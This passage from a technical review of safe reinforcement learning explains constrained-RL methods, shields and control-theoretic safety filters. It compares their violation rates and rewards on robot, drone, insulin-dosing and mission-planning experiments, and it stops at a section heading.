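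These percentages count single episodes, whereas a CMDP constrains the average cost. If an agent's average cost is exactly at the limit and its episodes scatter evenly around it, half of them will exceed the limit even though the agent satisfies the constraint. A violation rate of 50 percent therefore need not mean failure, though here the average cost of 34 shows that the car was still over budget. The results also depended on the underlying algorithm. With two others, DDPG and TD3, the car exceeded the limit in about 99 percent of episodes under any of the three controllers. With PPO, a four-legged robot exceeded it in fewer than 1 percent of episodes on three of four tasks, even with the classical method. This may be partly because a robot that can hardly walk meets few hazards.

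### Averages that hide bad runs

A trained policy that CRAX would count as safe can still exceed its limit in individual episodes. In a swimming task, one of the finished policies that Zhang and colleagues tested had an average cost of 22.4 but exceeded its limit in 28 percent of episodes.

An agent can also stay within its allowed violation rate on average but exceed it in one type of situation. In *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning*, Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues (2026) trained agents to plan air strikes in a commercial wargame simulator. Before each mission, the agent chooses one complete plan, including the route, the weapons and whether to go at all. A mission breaks the limits if a crewed aircraft is lost, returns with too little fuel or enters closed airspace, and the agents were allowed to break them on 5 percent of missions. One agent trained with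 CPO did so on 3.4 percent of its test missions, but all of those violations occurred in one of the five scenarios, where the rate was 17 percent.

An agent's most probable plan can be much safer than its policy as a whole. When Bagci and colleagues always flew the most probable plan, agents trained with PPO-Lagrangian broke a limit on 12 of 3,000 missions. When they instead sampled plans according to the agents' probabilities, the count rose to 174, or 5.8 percent, which is over the budget. They attribute part of the difference to exploration left over from unfinished training. Anyone who uses such an agent to suggest alternative plans would see the higher rate.

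### Keeping the limit by giving up the task

In the hardest version of the six-legged walking task, the robot has to keep four of its six feet off the ground. Plain PPO ignored the rule and earned a reward of 15.6 at a cost of 136. The five methods at the top of the table kept their average costs below 2, far inside the budget, but they did so by hardly moving and earned rewards of 0.0 or 0.1. CRAX counts all five as safe, and the task is one of P3O's eight wins because its reward of 0.1 was the highest among the methods within budget.

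Perhaps no robot can walk well under that rule. The air-strike experiments are more informative because a good plan did exist there. Bagci and colleagues trained three constrained methods, PPO-Lagrangian, CPO and FOCOPS, to plan missions with nothing external to block a dangerous plan. They trained each method three times in each of the two hardest scenarios, for 18 results. In 16 of them, the agent's preferred plan was to stand down or turn back on most missions. In the other two, both from PPO-Lagrangian, the agent found a plan that destroyed targets and broke no limit in 200 test missions.

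Plain PPO found plans like that in three of its six attempts at the same scenarios, so standing down was not the only safe choice. Before finding them, it went through a period in which about two thirds of its training missions in the scenario broke a limit. In its other three attempts, it settled on plans that broke a limit on nearly every mission.

Bagci and colleagues hypothesize that agents trained with these three constrained methods gave up on attacking too early, because their first real attacks mostly went badly, the penalty rose, and they could always stand down without breaking a limit. This is plausible because it takes at least 59 missions without a violation to show with 95 percent confidence that a plan fails no more than 5 percent of the time, and an agent that abandons a plan after a few losses never collects that evidence.

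A violation rate must be reported with a measure of how much work the agent did, because an agent that does nothing commits no violations. If the delivery robot stayed in the mail room all day, someone who read only the accident log would conclude that it had learned its limit perfectly. By the definition used so far, it would have learned a limit, since training shaped its own choices, but that limit would forbid far more than it should.

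### More computation, better tuning

Much of the reward that a constrained agent seems to give up for safety can be recovered by tuning. Tomilin and colleagues varied the settings of their methods one at a time on the easiest versions of three tasks. On the goal and pushing tasks, PPO-Lagrangian, its PID version and FOCOPS finished within about 1.5 of the budget in all but one configuration, but their reward varied far more. One setting in PPO controls how far a single update may shift the policy. Lowering it from 0.3 to 0.1 raised PPO-Lagrangian's reward for pushing the block from 25 to 81, while the cost stayed at about 25. Plain PPO, with the original setting, had earned 64.5 at nine times the permitted cost.

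Other methods were more sensitive to their settings. P3O's average cost on the arm task reached almost 50 under one configuration. Sauté RL's results depended heavily on one setting, which controls how it discounts the remaining budget. At one value, it exceeded the limit, with costs between 84 and 102. At another, it stayed well within budget, but its rewards on the goal and pushing tasks fell below zero. Its poor results in the table may therefore reflect the chosen setting more than the idea behind the method, though an engineer deploying it would also have to choose a setting.

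Starting on easier levels sometimes improved results on the hardest one. When Tomilin and colleagues split training equally among the three difficulty levels, results on the hardest level improved for the walker and for the humanoid under the low ceiling, and for most methods on the arm task, but not on the goal task.

Longer training does not stop an agent's cost from hovering around the limit. Tomilin and colleagues gave a four-legged robot the same speed limit in CRAX and in Safety-Gymnasium and trained it with PPO-Lagrangian for only two million steps. In both simulators, the reward leveled off near 3,000 while the cost kept oscillating around the budget of 25. The agent had reached that budget early, and PPO-Lagrangian gave it no incentive to reduce its cost further.

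People can set a lower budget, and PPO-Lagrangian adapted to a budget of 15 on every task. But cutting the budget from 25 to 15 lost much more reward than raising it from 25 to 35 gained. Longer training also means more exposure to danger if it takes place in the real world. An agent that used exactly its budget of 25 on every 1,000-step run would accumulate 12.5 million units of cost over 500 million steps. The air-strike agents trained on only 8,000 missions each, and more training might well make them stand down less often, as Bagci and colleagues suggest. But it would also mean more failed missions, so their remedy depends on having a good simulator.

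### New surroundings

The agents in Safety Gym face a new arrangement of obstacles on every run, so they cannot stay within budget by memorizing a route. This is evidence that training can teach an agent to avoid hazards in general, but the same program generates all the arrangements, with the same kinds of objects in similar numbers. Ray and colleagues proposed two harder tests, in which either the safety rules or the task changes while the other stays the same. They conjectured that a rule such as not hitting people would carry over between tasks better than a reward would.

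One CRAX experiment comes close to the first test. Tomilin and colleagues trained plain PPO on the hardest levels with no limit, then continued training those agents under the limit. For the two-legged walker, this worked better than imposing the limit from the start, because agents trained under the limit throughout had become too cautious. On the arm task, every method except FOCOPS still exceeded the limit at the end, so an agent that learns the skill before the limit is imposed can keep breaking the limit even after constrained training.

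Those agents kept learning after the change. A stricter test freezes the policy before changing its surroundings. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026) reports such a test with simulated agents that must avoid obstacles and one another. All the methods had trained with three agents. When more agents were added to a map of the same size, every method except the paper's own failed to stay safe, and many broke down completely. A crowded map is harder as well as unfamiliar, so poor transfer may not explain all the failures.

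*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Its method, SOOPER, stayed within its constraints throughout learning on every task, even when its starting policy came from an environment with different dynamics. It also did so on a physical robot. But SOOPER works by improving an existing policy, which in some of the tests was deliberately conservative, so its safety may be due as much to that policy as to anything the agent later learned about the limit.

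The most direct test is in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026). The researchers used eight constrained methods, including PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, to train agents to recommend insulin doses and meals to simulated patients with diabetes. Too much insulin can cause dangerously low blood sugar, and too little leaves it too high. The agents kept blood sugar in the healthy range most of the time for the patients they had trained with, but they frequently broke the safety requirements with new patients. This happened with every family of methods, in both main types of diabetes and in all three age groups.

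Patients differ in how strongly they respond to insulin and how fast they absorb it, and the agent can't observe either directly. It receives glucose measurements, the insulin still active in the body and a record of meals. A dose that was safe for the training patients can be too large for a more sensitive patient, even if their data look alike at that moment. The same rule applies to every patient, but which actions break it depends on the patient. The agents had learned which actions were safe for the patients in their training set.

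## How does a shield enforce a limit from outside the agent?

Before the agent takes its first action, an algorithm works out which actions the shield will block in each situation. Unlike the insulin agents' limit, the shield's limit therefore does not depend on what the agent has learned.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) explains the method with a hot water tank. An agent controls the inlet valve and tries to save energy. The heater's consumption depends on how full the tank is, but nobody knows exactly how, so the agent has to learn this by trial and error. But the safety requirements are known. The 100-liter tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds to limit wear. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 liters a second, and 0 to 1 liter a second flows out.

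### From a rule to a list of permitted actions

Engineers first write the rule in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. G means "at every step", and X means "at the next step", which here is one second later. ∧ means "and", and A → B means "if A, then B".

G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100)

∧ G((open ∧ X close) → XX close ∧ XXX close)

∧ G((close ∧ X open) → XX open ∧ XXX open)

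The second line applies when the valve closes. If the valve is open now and closed a second from now, it must also be closed two and three seconds from now. The third line sets the same requirement for opening. A program turns the rule into an automaton, a simple machine that keeps only the part of the history needed to apply the rule. For the valve, this is its position and how long it has been in that position.

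A second automaton models only how the level in the tank can change, without probabilities or information about the heater. It must allow everything the real tank can do but may also allow things the real tank never does, which makes it both simple and cautious.

The algorithm then combines the two automata into a game. On each turn, the environment produces a new water level and the system opens or closes the valve. Treating the environment as an opponent makes the algorithm account for the worst case. The tank's game has 602 states. One represents every violation of the rule. Another, which Alshiekh and colleagues call the paradise state, represents every case in which the tank does something the model rules out. The algorithm counts that state as a win for the system because the shield only has to work in environments that fit the model.

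Next, the algorithm finds the winning region, the set of states from which the system can obey the rule forever, whatever the environment does. It works backward from failure, removing states that could lead to it. Suppose the tank holds 1 liter and the valve has to stay closed for one more second. The tank could run dry, so the algorithm removes this state. It also removes the state with 2 liters and two more closed seconds, because a second later the tank could be in the state just removed. Closing the valve at 3 liters could lead directly to that 2-liter state, so the algorithm rules out that action. But the state with 3 liters and an open valve stays in the region, because the system can leave the valve open. The algorithm continues until it finds no more states to remove.

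The finished shield permits an action only if all its possible results lie in the winning region. In the tank's model, a level below 1 counts as dry and a level above 99 as overflowing. The table shows the worst case for four actions, assuming the fastest outflow after closing and the fastest net inflow after opening.

| Action | Level at the start | After 1 second | After 2 seconds | After 3 seconds | Permitted? |
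|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the valve | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Close the valve | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | No |
| Open the valve | 93 | 95 | 97 | 99 | Yes |
| Open the valve | 94 | 96 | 98 | 100 | No |

The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 liters and closing it below 4. The tank also stays safe after the three seconds are up. The system can close the valve at 99 liters, so the level cannot rise, and open it at 1 liter, where the inflow of at least 1 liter a second will match or exceed the outflow.

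Alshiekh and colleagues proved that a shield built this way always leaves at least one action available, and that the rule holds as long as the environment fits the model. They also proved that the shield blocks only actions that could lead to a violation in some environment that fits the model. Some of these actions may be safe in the real tank. For example, closing the valve at 3 liters is harmless at night if nobody draws water, but the shield blocks it because the model does not include the time of day.

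They tested shields on four kinds of task. Robots in two small grid worlds had to visit colored regions in order without hitting walls, staying too long on a bomb or, in one world, colliding with another moving agent. A simulated car had to drive around a block, and its shield's only input was which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. In the water tank task, agents found the best policy with or without a shield, but much sooner with one. The shields for these three tasks took two seconds or less to compute.

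The fourth task was Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine picks up divers. The shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out and stopped it from surfacing without divers while it still had enough oxygen. The submarine never broke either rule, and its score was about the same as without the shield. However, the shield got the oxygen level and depth directly from the simulator, while the agent saw only the screen. In the grid worlds, the shield's model was exact. These experiments are good evidence that the method works when the model and the readings are right, but they do not test it when either is wrong.

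### Blocking an action before or after the agent chooses

A shield can act before or after the agent's choice. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose freely and changes the action only if it is unsafe. This kind of shield works even with an agent that has finished learning, and the agent doesn't need any information about the shield. The agent can also submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield will carry out the highest-ranked safe one. Alshiekh and colleagues keep a post-posed shield running after training because the final policy may still choose unsafe actions.

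*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) reviews 47 papers on methods that guarantee safety during both training and use, and sorts the methods into three types. In the table, φ(s, a) is 1 if the filter can verify that action a is safe in state s, and ψ(s) is a substitute action known to be safe. The last column shows what happens to a delivery robot whose policy favors 1.5 meters a second where the highest safe speed is 0.8.

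| Type | Action carried out | Result for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | a if φ(s, a) = 1, otherwise ψ(s) | It stops, if stopping is the substitute |
| Projection | The action closest to a for which φ = 1 | It moves at 0.8 meters a second |
| Masking | An action chosen only from those for which φ = 1 | It chooses a speed between 0 and 0.8 |

Replacement needs only one action known to be safe, so it is often the easiest type to build. The substitute can come from a fallback controller, a simple controller that engineers trust, or from a random choice among the safe actions. Masking works well when the agent has few possible actions. If a policy goes forward with probability 0.5, left with 0.3 and stops with 0.2, and going forward is unsafe, the mask removes that option and rescales the other two probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4. When actions vary continuously, masking requires computing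 the whole set of safe actions at every step, and Krasowski and colleagues knew of no efficient general way to do this.

Projection changes the agent's action as little as possible, but it caused the most practical trouble in their experiments. Small numerical errors sometimes left the program unable to find any safe action. Projected actions also lie at the edge of what is allowed, which often left few safe choices at the next step. All three types prevented every violation in their tests, which included stabilizing a simulated drone. Replacement earned the most reward on the drone task, averaged over five learning algorithms. They recommend projection mainly to engineers who already have a suitable filter of the kinds described next.

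### Filters for continuous motion

A robot's position and speed vary continuously, so engineers cannot list its states the way they can for the tank. Control engineers have developed their own safety filters for such systems, all of which rely on a safe set, the states from which some sequence of actions can keep the system safe from then on. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but it is already outside the safe set because no action can prevent the crash.

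Suppose the delivery robot is driving straight toward the top of the stairs. It is d meters from the edge, its speed is v meters a second, and its brakes slow it by 2 meters a second every second. It needs v²/4 meters to stop, which is 1 meter at a speed of 2 meters a second. The filter checks a new command every tenth of a second.

The simplest filter switches to a fallback controller, an arrangement called the Simplex architecture. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the rule in one line:

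action = the agent's action if the predicted next state is in the safe set, otherwise the fallback's action

If the robot is 1.25 meters from the edge and keeps moving at 2 meters per second, it will be 1.05 meters away at the next check. It could still stop from there, so the filter lets the command through. At 1.05 meters, the same command would leave only 0.85 meters, too little to stop in, so the fallback controller brakes hard. The robot stops 5 centimeters from the edge, which is probably a smaller margin than its owners would want.

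A control barrier function replaces this sudden switch with a gradual limit. Engineers look for a function b that is zero or positive throughout a safe set and negative outside it. They then require

b(next state) − b(present state) ≥ −α × b(present state)

where α is between 0 and 1. The filter chooses the permitted command closest to the agent's. For the robot, b can be d − v²/4, the distance to spare after braking. With α = 0.2, this margin can shrink by at most a fifth at each step. At 2 meters from the edge and a speed of 2, the margin is 1 meter. One step later at the same speed it is 0.8, which is just allowed. Another step at that speed would reduce it to 0.6, below the limit of 0.64, so the filter trims the speed to about 1.96. The robot therefore starts to slow down 1.8 meters from the edge.

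A predictive safety filter uses a plan instead of such a function. At each step, it looks for a sequence of commands u₀, u₁ and so on that will

minimize |u₀ − the agent's action|², with every predicted state within the limits and the last one in a small set known to be safe

For the robot, that small set could be standing still on the landing. The filter carries out only the first command, then plans again. If it cannot find a new plan, it can continue with the previous one. The range of situations it can handle depends on how far ahead it plans. With a half-second plan, it can handle speeds only up to 1 meter a second, because the robot cannot stop from a higher speed in that time.

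Reachability analysis computes the largest safe set, or a close approximation to it. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) gives the central formula, which in words is

V(x) = the largest value, over all ways of controlling the system from state x, of the smallest safety margin along the way

If the margin is the distance to the edge, the best the robot can do is brake fully, so V is again d − v²/4. At 0.8 meters from the edge and a speed of 2, V is −0.2, so the robot is certain to fall even though it is still on the landing. The same paper notes that controllers based on V are too cautious because they do not let V decrease, so engineers usually let the filter intervene only near the boundary of the safe set.

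These filters do their computing at different times. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, explain that reachability analysis takes a lot of computation in advance but little afterward. A barrier function takes less computation to construct, but is generally hard to find for complicated systems and usually covers only part of the largest safe set. A predictive filter needs little preparation but must solve a planning problem at every step. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) favors Simplex for small, time-critical computers, partly because barrier-function filters need optimization at each step and can make the commands chatter.

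### What the guarantee depends on

Hobbs and colleagues explain that a verified filter keeps the system safe whatever controller it supervises. Engineers therefore do not have to repeat the safety proof each time they retrain the agent. This is a large advantage over constrained reinforcement learning, where the policy's limit may change with every update. But the proof holds only under certain conditions, which someone has to check.

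The rule must cover what people care about. The two Seaquest rules cover oxygen and divers, so the shield doesn't stop the submarine from colliding with an enemy. The tank's rule doesn't cover temperature, so water hot enough to scald someone would not break it. Engineers sometimes narrow a rule on purpose because no robot could obey the full version. Krasowski and colleagues describe rules that don't count a collision against the robot if another party made it inevitable.

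The model must also allow for every relevant event that can happen. If a pressure surge raises the inflow to 2.5 liters a second, opening the valve at 93 liters could bring the level to 100.5. The shield permits opening the valve because its model rules out such a surge. In the game, the surge leads to the paradise state and counts as a win, even though the real tank overflows.

Accurate sensing matters just as much. If the gauge reads 2 liters too low, the shield may allow the valve to open when the tank holds 95 liters, and the level could reach 101. If engineers know that the gauge can be off by 2 liters in either direction, they can move the thresholds to 91 and 6. Errors in a camera-based system are much harder to allow for, because someone has to establish how large they can be. Krasowski and colleagues conclude that a provably safe autonomous system also needs a verified perception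 module.

Finally, the system has to start inside the safe set. If engineers turn on the shield when the tank holds 2 liters and the valve has just closed and must stay closed for two more seconds, the shield can't guarantee that the tank won't run dry.

### Why the computation grows so fast

The robot's safe set was easy to calculate because it depended on only two variables, distance and speed. For most systems, reachability analysis has to compute V at many points on a grid, and each additional variable multiplies the number of points. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) calculates this growth for a grid with 101 points per variable, where each additional variable makes the grid 101 times larger.

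| State variables | Grid points |
|---|---|
| 2 | 10,201 |
| 4 | More than 100 million |
| 6 | More than 1 trillion |

With six variables, storing one number for each grid point takes several terabytes. A robot moving across a floor might need four variables: two for position, one for direction and one for speed. A person walking nearby adds two for position and two for velocity, which makes eight variables and a grid of about 10 quadrillion points. An arm with six joints needs twelve variables. Chen and Tomlin (2015), in *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems*, put the practical limit of exact methods at about five variables, and Krasowski and colleagues put it at four.

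Some systems avoid this growth because of their structure. Chen and Tomlin showed how to combine the answers for a system's parts into the exact answer for the whole, provided the parts do not affect each other. A system of six variables that splits into three independent pairs would need three grids of 10,201 points instead of one with more than a trillion. But the problem of a robot avoiding a person does not split so neatly, because whether they collide depends on both of them.

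Shields for discrete problems face the same growth, but their models can leave out everything irrelevant to the rule. The Seaquest shield tracked only depth, oxygen and divers. Engineers can use such a shield with a very complicated agent as long as they can describe the danger simply, which is easier for an overflowing tank than for a busy street.

### Too much caution, or no safe action at all

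Engineers who are unsure about the environment can widen the model, but this makes the shield more restrictive. If they allowed for an inflow of up to 10 liters a second, the shield would have to forbid opening the valve above 69 liters, because three seconds could add 30. The agent could no longer top up a tank that was three-quarters full, even if the real inflow never exceeded 2 liters a second. Krasowski and colleagues point out that, in the extreme, a car might only ever be allowed to stand still at the side of the road.

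A small change to the model can make a shield impossible. Suppose the outflow could reach 2 liters a second while the inflow might be as low as 1. The level could then fall even with the valve open, so no way of operating the valve would guarantee that the tank never ran dry. The winning region would be empty, and the algorithm would reveal this before anyone ran the tank.

Many environments contain some risk that no action can remove, so probabilistic shields limit the chance of breaking the rule instead of ruling it out. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) credits the idea to Jansen and colleagues. The shield computes the chance that each action will lead to a violation, assuming that the agent acts as safely as possible afterward, and blocks the riskier actions. It usually looks only a limited number of steps ahead, because over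 an unlimited future even a tiny risk per step often makes a violation practically certain. If a danger lies beyond those steps, the agent can end up in a situation where every option is dangerous.

A fixed limit on risk can also produce a deadlock. If the limit is 5 percent and the agent's only options carry risks of 8 and 12 percent, the shield blocks both and the agent has nothing left to do. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by comparing each action with the safest one available. Their shield permits an action if

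δ × the action's risk ≤ the lowest available risk

where δ is between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, the shield permits anything up to twice the lowest risk, so both options pass. With δ = 1, only the safest passes. At least one action is always available, and if some action carries no risk, the shield blocks every action that does. But the rule no longer caps the risk itself. If the safest action has a 50 percent chance of disaster, δ = 0.5 permits one that is certain to end in disaster. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues also describe a fixed limit that falls back on the safest available action when none meets it, which seems the better choice where people could be hurt.

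Their shield also reduces the computation by working while the agent acts. A service robot driving down a corridor has no decision to make until it reaches the end. Meanwhile, the shield computes the risks of the next set of choices, including what other robots nearby might do. Because it doesn't have to examine situations that never come up, it can handle large or changing environments. Könighofer and colleagues demonstrated this on a two-player version of the computer game Snake. But the method has no guaranteed maximum computing time, so the agent has to be able to wait safely for an answer, which a robot in a corridor usually can do but a car on a highway cannot.

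Adaptive shields address errors in the model. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) describes a method by Pranger and colleagues that updates the model from observations during operation and periodically computes a new shield. This can also reduce unnecessary caution. If the water tank's inflow had never exceeded 1.5 liters a second, a new shield could allow the valve to open at up to 94.5 liters. But if the inflow then rose to 2 liters a second, the tank could overflow before the next update. The survey by Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues notes the same weakness in a filter for continuous systems. The filter learns how large disturbances are, so a sudden increase can make it temporarily unsafe.

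Adapting the model does not help with an agent that stays safe by doing nothing, as the six-legged robots and many of the air-strike planners did. A rule that only forbids things usually permits inaction. To prevent it, engineers need a rule that requires something good to happen eventually, such as "keep returning to the charging station". An ordinary shield cannot enforce such a rule by blocking violations, because at any moment the robot might still return later.

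Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the STARs*, built shields for a class of rules that includes these. Their shield gradually raises the probability that an already trained policy takes actions leading toward the required goal. People can adjust the strength of this effect while the agent is running, for example by raising it when a robot's battery is low. The shield can also adapt to new rules or a motor failure without retraining the agent. Anand and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a weak enough setting barely reduces the agent's reward and the agent still eventually meets the goal. This may take a long time, however, and the shield needs a correct model of where each action can lead. They tested the shield on a simulated robot moving around a grid.

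## When have external constraints done better than learned ones in experiments?

In most direct comparisons, agents with a safety filter broke their limits far less often than agents that had to learn those limits, and they usually earned at least as much reward. Learned limits did better where a filter covered only some of the rules, and the two approaches tied on one simulated drone. But the filters usually had the advantage of a model or simulator that the learning agents lacked.

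### Filters against agents with no limit

Krasowski and colleagues trained the same algorithms with and without verified filters, and the filters prevented every violation. The agents had to balance a pendulum upright or hold a simulated drone steady while random forces pushed it. The researchers repeated every training run with ten random seeds. A seed fixes the chance events in a run, so a result that holds across many seeds is unlikely to be luck.

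Without a filter, three of the five algorithms (TD3, soft actor-critic or SAC, and PPO with continuous actions) produced drone policies with violation rates of 94 to 96 percent in the final tests. These policies also flew badly. SAC scored −0.88 without a filter and −0.15 with one that replaced unsafe actions with random safe ones (higher is better). That filter intervened on only 5 percent of steps. With a projection filter, SAC scored −0.20, and the filter intervened on about half of the steps.

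PPO did much better when it chose from a fixed list of actions. Without any filter, it finished with no violations and a score of −0.11. Replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones changed the score only slightly, to −0.13, but replacing them with a fallback controller's actions lowered it to −0.34. A filter adds little when an agent already flies safely, and it can lower the agent's score. But it would have been hard to predict which algorithm would turn out safe, and the unfiltered agents still broke limits during training.

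None of these unfiltered agents had a cost function or a budget, so the experiment compares filtered agents with agents that had no safety measure. This is a much easier test for the filters than a comparison with constrained reinforcement learning.

### Filters against agents trained to keep a limit

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared filtered agents with CPO on two Safety-Gymnasium tasks. In one, a simulated car drives to a goal inside a walled square with four pillars. In the other, it earns reward for driving fast around a circle inside the walls. Crossing a wall or hitting a pillar counts as a violation. The paper also tested plain SAC, whose only safety signal was that a violation ended the episode, so the agent lost all later reward. Each method had five seeds and trained for 100,000 steps on the goal task and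 150,000 on the circle task.

Their most reliable filter simulates each proposed action and then lets a fallback policy drive the simulated car for a fixed number of steps. If the car comes to a safe stop, the filter allows the agent's action. Otherwise, the fallback policy takes over.

With this filter, the agents had no violations in half a million training steps on the goal task and 750,000 on the circle task, counting all five seeds. CPO had the most violations on the goal task, and plain SAC had the most on the circle task. The filtered agents matched or exceeded the return of both, consistent with the same paper's theorem that a sufficiently permissive filter does not reduce reward in the long run. The filtered agents also learned faster on the circle task. Oh and colleagues suggest that this is because that task rewards high speed close to the walls, and the filter kept crashes from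 taking up the agents' training.

CPO had a low return on the goal task because it learned slowly, and it caught up when Oh and colleagues trained it for longer. On the circle task, it stayed behind the agents with the simulating filter even after it had finished learning. Plain SAC's violations leveled off during training, so it did learn to avoid the walls, but only after hitting them many times.

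*Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) compared an override with a Lagrange multiplier. The agents chose a command and how long to hold it before the next update. Longer intervals earned more reward because they save computing and communication, but a pendulum that goes too long without an update will fall over. In one version, a program predicted the tilt at the end of each interval. If the predicted tilt exceeded a threshold, the program substituted a command from a simple trusted controller and the shortest interval. In the Lagrangian version, the same prediction only triggered a penalty, which the training procedure adjusted.

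The table gives averages over three seeds, with 100 test episodes per seed. The intervals come from each version's best checkpoint, the saved copy of the policy with the highest average reward per step. The agents with the override had no violations in any of these tests.

| Task | Interval with the override | Interval with the Lagrangian penalty | Lagrangian violations at the best checkpoint | Lagrangian violations at the end of training |
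|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.385 s | 0.304 s | 7.95% | 43.49% |
| Pole on a cart | 0.308 s | 0.149 s | 0% | 0.26% |
| Drone in a vertical plane | 0.281 s | 0.188 s | 35.40% | 59.35% |

The Lagrangian agents had a budget of 0.01, or about one violation in a hundred steps, and they exceeded it on the pendulum and the drone. The outcome also depended heavily on the seed. The final pendulum policies averaged 43 percent, with a standard deviation of 49 percentage points.

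An agent could commit a violation without crashing. The pendulum's threshold was a tilt of 8.6 degrees, but an episode ended only at 60 degrees. For the drone, the two angles were 9.6 and 30 degrees. On the cart, both were 12 degrees, so a pole that passed the threshold ended the episode immediately and could add little to the violation count. Many episodes under the final cart policies ended early, so these policies were much less safe than their violation rate of 0.26 percent of steps suggests.

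Haroon and colleagues attribute the override's longer intervals to the agent's freedom to commit to them, whereas an agent penalized for every predicted violation has to hedge by updating more often. When they removed the override, the interval fell from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds on the pendulum, from 0.308 to 0.167 on the cart and from 0.281 to 0.222 on the drone, and the measure of the drone's sideways drift tripled. However, they also removed the penalty for triggering the override, so the experiment does not separate the two effects. Performance still declined late in training with the override. By the end, the drone's average interval was down to 0.151 seconds with the override and 0.132 with the Lagrangian penalty.

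The tie came on a harder problem involving a drone that could move in three dimensions. A Lagrangian agent trained with SAC had no violations and an interval of about 0.31 seconds, slightly longer than the 0.302 seconds of the agent with the override. Haroon and colleagues credit SAC for keeping the agent away from the limit, because it rewards some randomness in the policy. The three comparisons in the table all used an older algorithm, DQN, which may have caused some of the Lagrangian agents' trouble there.

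In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a simulated drone was supposed to follow a vertical loop that went through a ceiling 3 meters up. Agents trained with penalties or CMDP methods either strayed far from the loop or broke through the ceiling. Most of the certified and shielded agents stayed below it but flew more cautiously than necessary. The paper's own method was tested with limits on both sides as well as above, and it had no violations from 1,000 starting states with any seed.

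### Limits that the filter left out

*Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a filter that used a model of the system's motion learned from data with two other methods, SAC with a fixed penalty and SAC with a Lagrange multiplier. The results depended on which limits the filter covered.

When a drone had to follow a path in three dimensions, the filtered agent earned a return of 213, compared with 204 for the Lagrangian agent and 192 for the one with the fixed penalty. But the filter did not cover all the limits on speed, angle and turning rate, and the filtered drone broke some of them. The other two agents finished with no violations because they were trained on a cost that counted every limit. An engineer who looked only at the return and the limits covered by the filter would have chosen the filtered agent and missed its violations.

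On a simpler drone, where the filter covered every limit, the filtered agent had 5.7 violations per 1,000 steps during training, compared with 24.5 for the Lagrangian agent and 13.8 for the fixed-penalty agent. Its return was slightly lower than the Lagrangian agent's, by about 3 points.

New limits are easier to add to a cost function than to a filter. To discourage speeding, a designer only has to add one to the cost whenever the drone exceeds the speed limit, and the agent learns during training which earlier actions led to speeding. A filter has to predict which actions will lead to speeding before the drone speeds up, and each new limit may conflict with the others. For example, a drone may need to tilt sharply to stay below its speed limit when another rule forbids sharp tilts. Filter designers therefore have a reason to cover only the worst dangers.

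### A small drone, in simulation and in the air

*safe-control-gym* (2021) introduced simulated tasks for comparing control engineers' methods with reinforcement learning. Unlike most such simulators, it can supply the equations of motion and the constraints, and repeat the same disturbances for every method.

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, simulated the Crazyflie 2.0, a drone small enough to hold in one hand. The drone had to fly a figure-eight in five seconds, but its position limits were 5 percent tighter than the figure-eight, so following the path perfectly would break them. The researchers trained every agent five times. CPO and another well-known method, Safe Explorer, failed to learn the task, and the researchers attributed this to the task's many variables and the difficulty of staying safe. The remaining agents were PPO agents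 trained behind a predictive safety filter and PPO agents trained without one, some of which received a fixed penalty for violations.

Agents trained with the filter broke a limit on about 0.2 percent of training steps. Agents trained without it did so on 83 percent of steps with no penalty and on 67 percent with the most effective penalty. The filter let a few violations through because the researchers had softened its constraints so that it could always find an answer. They then tested all the agents with the filter on, and none broke a limit. The best agent trained with the filter earned a return of 214 out of a possible 250, and the best trained without it earned 210.

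The filter's planning made each training step about five times slower, but the filtered agents needed only about half as many steps to reach a return of 200. In a second, more detailed simulator, where each step was already slow, training without the filter was only 13 percent faster per step.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained agents in the detailed simulator, then flew each policy five times on a real Crazyflie. The best agent trained behind the filter earned 316 out of a possible 375. An agent trained with a penalty earned 312, and one trained with neither earned 264. These flights are good evidence that an agent works better with a filter if it has trained with one. They do not compare a filter with a learned limit, because the filter protected every agent during the flights.

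They also show how a guarantee can weaken on hardware. In simulation, the researchers set the filter's allowance for model error at the largest error they measured. On the real drone, the largest error was 0.127, but they regarded the highest values as outliers and set the allowance at 0.052. That was probably sensible for a small drone in a laboratory, but the filter no longer allowed for the worst errors they had seen.

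### When a neural network judges the danger

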